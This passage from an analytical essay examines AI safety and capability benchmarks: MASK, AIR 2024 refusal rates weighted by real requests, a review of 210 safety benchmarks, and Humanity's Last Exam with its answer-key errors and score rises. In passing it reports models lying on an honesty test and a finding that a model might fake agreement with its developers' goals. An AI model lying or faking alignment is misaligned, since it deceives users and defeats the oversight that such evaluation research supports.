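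Some later results agree with theirs. The Center found that larger models were no more honest on MASK, and Grok 4.1 lied more often on it than Grok 4 had. These isolated comparisons can't replace a new calculation across many models.

Repeating the study on today's leading models would require new capability benchmarks, because those models score too close to the top of MMLU for it to rank them reliably. The models would also be much more alike than the original 26, which ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of ability narrows, so a lower correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that a benchmark had become a better test of safety.

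### From a score to a claim about safety

Ren and colleagues are clear that a low capabilities correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation close to zero. A low correlation makes it less likely that a good score merely reflects general capability, but the builder still has to show that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, a property called construct validity.

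*The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies a method from psychological testing to this question. A score by itself describes performance on one dataset. To claim anything broader, a researcher has to state the claim, list the assumptions that connect it to the score, look for evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. If even one assumption fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion.

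xAI's rule that a model must lie on fewer than half of MASK's questions provides a good example. Suppose a model lies on 43% of them. The company might first infer that it would lie about as often on new questions of the same kind. This requires a large enough sample and a model that hasn't trained on the test. It might next infer that the model would do equally well on other honesty tests, then that it is honest to the same degree in general. That last step depends on whether MASK's situations represent the ways in which a model might deceive people. Finally, the company uses the result to permit a release, which makes sense only if the limit reflects how much harm the remaining lies could do. A low capabilities correlation helps with the claim about honesty in general. It does nothing to justify a limit of one in two.

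Researchers have collected much of the evidence needed for such an argument about ImageNet. When one group rebuilt the test with new photographs chosen the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Rankings also held on other collections of pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet can support claims about which models are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

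That is enough to track progress in image recognition, but safety often requires more. A company can use a ranking to see which of two training methods produces fewer lies, which is what Hendrycks needs if researchers are to compete on honesty. But to decide whether the better model lies rarely enough to release, the company also needs to know how often it lies. If absolute scores carry over as badly for honesty as they do for photographs, a model could meet a limit like xAI's and still lie much more often in use than it did in the test.

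### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

Yu and colleagues looked at how well safety benchmarks support claims about real harm. They searched major conferences and online collections of papers for terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming", and kept the papers that introduced a relevant benchmark. They classified the benchmarks in batches. After 160 they had stopped finding new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure. Because they didn't draw a random sample, their percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks as a whole.

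| Feature | Number of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Relies mainly or only on the share of passes and failures | 166 |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges with a model | 143 |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| Documents its blind spots | 72 |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

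The three most common features are close to what Hendrycks and Woodside recommend, but Yu and colleagues count all three as weaknesses. Real users return to a subject over many messages, and a pass rate counts a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas as equal failures. They criticise HarmBench for combining very different kinds of harm into one success rate. Hendrycks's design rules may therefore help persuade researchers to use a benchmark while making its scores harder to connect with harm.

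The review also demonstrates how much the choice of prompts can affect a safety score. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and combined them with an estimate of how often people ask for each kind of content. The estimate came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They calculated

$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

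Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe in both categories. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real requests, and violence or extremism 0.79%. At those rates, the model would give about 10.3 harmful answers involving sexual content per 1,000 real requests, and about 1.2 involving violence or extremism.

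By Yu and colleagues' numbers, a model that refuses more of the benchmark's requests can even be expected to give more harmful answers. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the requests overall, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 70.9%. But if we add up the expected frequencies for the four kinds of content they examined (self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence), Opus would give about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and Llama about 14. Llama's total is lower because it refused more of the requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common.

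This doesn't show that Llama was safer. The calculation gives a sexual story the same weight as a useful answer about an attack, but many people would accept several extra stories to avoid one such answer. WildChat's users may not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's. Still, a reader who saw only the overall refusal rates wouldn't know that the models' ranking depended on such choices.

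Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations and provide a checklist for benchmark builders. They want builders to state what a test leaves out, justify any severity scale, report uncertainty, record exactly which model and settings they used, and draw prompts from real use. They also recommend asking the people affected what they consider harmful and revising benchmarks as risks change. Hendrycks advises against frequent revision, but builders could partly reconcile the two positions by keeping an old version for comparison when they add a new one.

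When they applied the recommendations to AIR 2024, it did well on the source of its definitions, which come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. It did worse on uncertainty, because it reports refusal rates without a margin of error, and on realism, because a language model wrote most of its prompts. It also tests only single exchanges, so it would miss a user who gradually persuades a model to comply with a harmful request over a long conversation.

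The case study shows that the recommendations can expose gaps in a respected benchmark. It doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow them predict harm better. To test that, researchers would need to compare models' scores before release with records of what the models did afterwards, and companies hold most of those records.

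## Do capability benchmarks built by a safety group speed up AI capabilities?

The Center for AI Safety also builds tests that mainly measure what AI systems can do. It released two with the company Scale AI in 2025: Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions, and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance jobs. If researchers follow benchmarks, these two should lead them to make AI more capable, which Hendrycks and Woodside had told safety researchers to avoid. Researchers and companies clearly use Humanity's Last Exam, but there is little evidence that it made AI more capable than it would otherwise have been, and not much more evidence that it improved any government's decisions.

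### What Hendrycks and Woodside asked for

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside described an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety. One of its three pillars is "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning that safety work should speed up general AI capability as little as possible. By general capability they mean skills such as prediction, reasoning and planning, as opposed to a specialised use like climate modelling. They hoped to bring many more people into safety research, and if those people advanced capabilities as a side effect, recruiting them could do more harm than good.

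They don't trust intuition about which projects are harmless, so they ask researchers to measure a method's effect on capability as well as on safety. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs that look unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers that are better at recognising ordinary photographs also tend to be better at this. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. If $\Delta C$ is the gain in capability, $\Delta S$ the gain on the safety measure, and $b$ the usual gain in safety for each point of capability, the part that counts is

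$$\Delta S - b\,\Delta C$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5. A method that raises accuracy by four points and anomaly detection by two has improved anomaly detection only as much as expected from the trend. If accuracy had stayed the same, both points would be an improvement beyond the trend.

This test is for methods, and a benchmark isn't a method. An exam published by the Center can affect capabilities only through what other people do with it. Hendrycks has also contributed to capabilities directly. Early in his career, he spent a week on capabilities work to gain the freedom to choose his own projects, and came up with GELU, a component later used in BERT and the GPT models.

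But Hendrycks's theory is about what other people do with benchmarks. In the same 2022 essays, he and Woodside wrote that a new metric makes it possible to steer a great deal of resources towards "whatever area the new metric emphasizes". They recommended this as a way to help safety, but didn't say why a capability metric wouldn't steer resources towards capabilities.

Hendrycks and Woodside did discuss a similar problem: even pure safety research could hasten the spread of AI, because customers are more likely to use a system they consider safe. They thought this effect was very small compared with working on capabilities directly, and warned that someone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing AI risk at all. They also accepted that a capability gain might one day be justified if safety research could not progress without it. Hendrycks could use either argument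 to defend Humanity's Last Exam. Almost any benefit justifies the exam if its effect on capabilities is tiny, but a substantial effect means the exam needs to have done some real good.

### How the exam was made

Hendrycks has said that a conversation with Elon Musk inspired the exam. Musk thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. He was already running xAI, so at least one developer wanted a harder test before the exam existed. Scale AI, the Center's partner, also sells developers data for training and testing models.

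*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. Its builders offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Each question needed a short answer that a computer could check and that nobody could quickly find online. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

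Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. All of them had to answer incorrectly, except that one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and a group of trained experts made the final selection. The public exam has 2,500 questions, about 41% of them in mathematics. The builders also kept a private set, which Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes as protection against contaminated training data and "benchmark hacking".

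Phan and colleagues say the exam gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point, which allows better-informed discussion of where AI is heading, what risks it may bring and how to govern it. This is the closest Hendrycks, a senior author, comes to explaining why a safety organisation should build a capability test. But the paper's discussion of the exam's impact doesn't mention that the exam might also speed up AI progress.

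### Errors in the answer key

Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but physicists have made it only a few atoms at a time, and it may not be a gas.

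The way the builders filtered questions made errors like this more likely. A model almost never matches a wrong answer key, so a question with a wrong key nearly always looks hard. Suppose a share $e$ of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer a share $a$ of the sound ones. After filtering, the share with wrong keys is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 5% of submissions have wrong answer keys and the models can answer 80% of the rest, about 21% of the remaining questions will have wrong keys. These numbers are invented, and expert review would remove some of the errors. But any benchmark builder who follows Hendrycks's advice to remove tasks that current models can do will face the same problem.

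Phan and colleagues had audited samples of the questions before releasing the exam. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, after each question's author had a chance to reply. Following the criticism, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to reject an answer, which they said was close to FutureHouse's procedure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts it takes to overrule an answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's unpublished experiments, and an outside reviewer may be wrong about those, but 18% is still a lot of disputed answers for a test of this kind.

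The builders had already paid people to report errors and removed questions that a model could answer with a web search. They later started HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, and in September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Both versions go against Hendrycks's earlier advice to design benchmarks that won't need revision.

### How much the scores rose

| When | Model | Questions | Accuracy |
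|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI o1 | Full set | 8.0% |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | Text only | 13.4% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Full set | 46.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Text only | 61.4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE-Diamond | 80.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two results on the full set, because the text-only set leaves out the 14% or so of questions that include a picture, and HLE-Diamond leaves out many more. On the full set, the best score rose by about 38 points in a little over a year. The May 2026 figure comes from Scale AI's leaderboard, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

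A cleaner set of questions can raise a score without any improvement in the model. If 15.4% of the answers in the key were wrong and Claude Opus 5.5 matched none of them, its score of 61.4% would mean it answered about 73% of the remaining questions correctly. So some of the difference between 61.4% and 80.2% may come from the cleaner questions.

The first scores were also artificially low, because the builders had removed questions that models of the time could answer. o1 helped to filter the questions but still got 8% of them right, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Phan and colleagues warned readers not to treat small gains near zero as progress. A rise to 46% is far too large to be explained by the filtering, but the early part of the curve looks steeper than it should.

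### Did developers train for it?

Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50% on the exam by the end of the year, since scores on other benchmarks had gone from near zero to near perfect very quickly. This was slightly too optimistic. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, held by Gemini 3 Deep Think. Scores on the exam therefore rose about as fast as its builders expected from earlier benchmarks. That doesn't rule out training for the exam, because developers probably trained for some of the earlier benchmarks too.

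In a 2025 online discussion of the exam, one commenter listed several ways a set of quantum physics questions might affect AI, only some of which would speed up capabilities. Training on the questions could make a model smarter, or could only teach it trivia about quantum physics. The benchmark could also help researchers find better methods by trial and error, but if models memorised the answers, the scores would be useless for choosing between methods.

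The private questions can help detect memorisation. If a model scored 60% on the public questions and 45% on equally hard private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public set or something close to it. But a developer could also buy thousands of new graduate-level questions in the same style, which would improve the model's scores on both sets. The newer models that did better on MMLU after extra training on similar questions benefited in this way.

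Researchers do use the exam for trial and error. *ReThinker* (2026) uses it to test a method that makes a model reconsider its reasoning, and *SCOPE* (2025) uses it to test a method that improves the prompts given to AI agents. Both methods are attempts to make AI generally more capable, and both papers rely on a test that the Center for AI Safety helped to build. However, the researchers would very likely have worked on the same methods without it, because the exam, unlike WMDP, has many close substitutes that are also hard and free to use.

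OpenAI and Google have both reported scores on the exam, and xAI made it a centrepiece of the launch of Grok 4, which scored about 25% without outside tools. Anthropic did not publish a score for Claude Opus 4, released the same year. But on HLE-Diamond in November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 23.2%, far behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. xAI should have done better if promoting the exam meant training hard for it, so the result suggests that general ability matters more than enthusiasm for the test. The comparison is rough because companies release models of different sizes, and a company can train for an exam without advertising it.

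### What the exam rewards

Hendrycks and Woodside divided truthfulness into accuracy, which they called a capability goal, and calibration and honesty, which they called safety goals. Humanity's Last Exam measures both accuracy and calibration, because models have to state their confidence along with each answer. In the first results, o1 got 8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 83%, so its stated confidence must typically have been about 90%. All eight models in that comparison had calibration errors above 70%.

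The builders of Humanity's Last Exam made accuracy the headline score, although a safety group could have chosen calibration. Accuracy gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and loses nothing if it is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* criticises most leading benchmarks, including this one, for scoring models this way. It also points out that the exam's calibration error measures only how well a model estimates the chance that an answer it has already given is right.

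Hendrycks and Woodside write in their own design rules that researchers compete on a benchmark's headline number and tend to ignore the others. If they are right, the exam's builders gave its capability part much more influence than its safety part.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work acceptable.

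In the first results, from October 2025, Manus scored highest, with 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to 3.75%, or nine projects. With so few successes, a difference of three projects could easily be chance. These systems are also well behind the best agents of late 2026, so we can't tell from their scores how much freelance work AI could do now.

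The index would be hard for developers to target because most of the projects are private and human graders can't check thousands of attempts a day as cheaply as a script can check exam answers. Human grading, which Hendrycks and Woodside advise against, may therefore be an advantage in a capability benchmark, since the builders can publish a score without giving companies a convenient tool for raising it. However, companies want agents that can do paid work far more than they want agents that can answer obscure exam questions.

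Forecasters have more reason to use the index than an exam, because it measures work people pay for. But a low score can be misleading. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the client accepts it only if every step goes well. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete about 1% of such projects. At 95% per step it would complete 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who looked only at the automation rate might see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

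Journalists mostly took the first results to mean that AI agents were still poor freelancers. That is useful for the public to know, but the coverage doesn't show that any developer, forecaster or official changed plans because of the index.

### The case against building them

Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked members of an online forum whether capability benchmarks do more good than harm. ("EV" stands for expected value.) The replies were opinions without data, but they set out the main objections. MichaelDickens thought the biggest harm was faster AI development, because benchmarks attract investment by making progress more visible and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. NickLaing added that a public ranking gives companies a clear target and a reason to compete for first place.

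MichaelDickens also doubted the main benefit. He thought that researchers had already published results that should have alarmed people, and that the people with power had ignored them. One example was Anthropic's finding that a model might pretend to share its developers' goals. He also complained that companies had released models that might have crossed the companies' own danger thresholds. NickLaing expected a real shock to the public to have more effect than any test result. Anthropic's decision that summer to reassign engineers after its security incidents partly supports NickLaing's view.

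But MichaelDickens's claim now looks too strong. Seven months after he wrote, OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's safeguards because of its cybersecurity evaluations, which tested a dangerous skill against a threshold. Humanity's Last Exam has no threshold, and its rules banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Its builders also say that a high score alone wouldn't show that a model can do research by itself. An official can therefore learn only a little from it about whether AI could help someone make a weapon or automate AI research.

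### The case for building them

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, offered funding for capability benchmarks through a request for proposals (RFP). Its reason, as quoted in *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, was that experts disagreed widely about whether extreme risks were close. A good benchmark would produce results that could change a sceptic's mind. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the programme, thought the benefits of better measurement would outweigh the harm of speeding up AI.

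To check whether others agreed with her team, she asked 47 experienced people who worked on reducing AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 of them thought it would. This is better evidence than a few forum comments, but the respondents were judging the plan before seeing its results, and some may have depended on the funder for money. Open Philanthropy later called for harder tests of AI agents, especially on skills relevant to global catastrophes, because models had already caught up with people on parts of existing tests.

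Other defenders argue that companies don't need public benchmarks because they can measure their progress every day with private ones, whereas the public sees only what someone publishes. If so, a public test gives outsiders a lot of information and developers very little. This is plausible for the largest companies but less convincing for universities and small companies, which can't afford to write 2,500 expert questions and may do a lot of their trial and error on public tests.

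Another defence is that benchmarks can help governments decide when to act. Many politicians don't expect AI to become dangerous soon, but might agree in advance to a rule that takes effect if a model passes a certain test. The EU's AI Act partly does this by letting the European Commission consider benchmarks, among other things, when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. However, the Act sets no threshold score on any benchmark, and it presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computation.

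Humanity's Last Exam has reached policy audiences. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that many officials read, described it in 2025 as one of the harder tests researchers had built because models were doing too well on the old ones. But a mention in a report doesn't show that the exam changed a rule, budget or decision, which a documented policy use would require.

### How large would the benefit have to be?

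A small chance of a large benefit could justify a small amount of acceleration. If a benchmark brings dangerous AI forward by one day but has a 1% chance of prompting governments to do something worth 100 extra days of preparation, the two effects cancel out on average. Nobody has measured either effect for Humanity's Last Exam, so both sides can choose figures that support their view.

Defenders often add that someone else would soon have built a similar exam. That is likely, because models were already scoring close to the maximum on MMLU and developers such as Musk were asking for something harder. Having a likely replacement greatly reduces the harm the Center could have done, but it reduces the benefit just as much, because officials could have learned the same thing from the other exam.

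Hendrycks could argue that benchmarks have a large effect on neglected problems and a small effect on crowded ones. Thousands of people were already trying to make models better at mathematics and science, so one more exam would hardly change their plans, while a test of honesty might attract people who had never considered the subject. He could then build both safety and capability benchmarks without contradicting himself. But the safety benchmarks that outsiders used most, HarmBench and WMDP, covered problems researchers were already working on, and those on truly neglected problems attracted few people. WMDP still added a safety problem to existing work, whereas Humanity's Last Exam did not need to add a new problem to capabilities research.

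If the exam did little to speed up AI, its main downside was the money and effort that went into it. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that somebody was going to write a hard exam anyway, so people who care about safety should leave it to those who don't and work on something else. The prize money alone would have paid for two benchmarks on the scale of WMDP.
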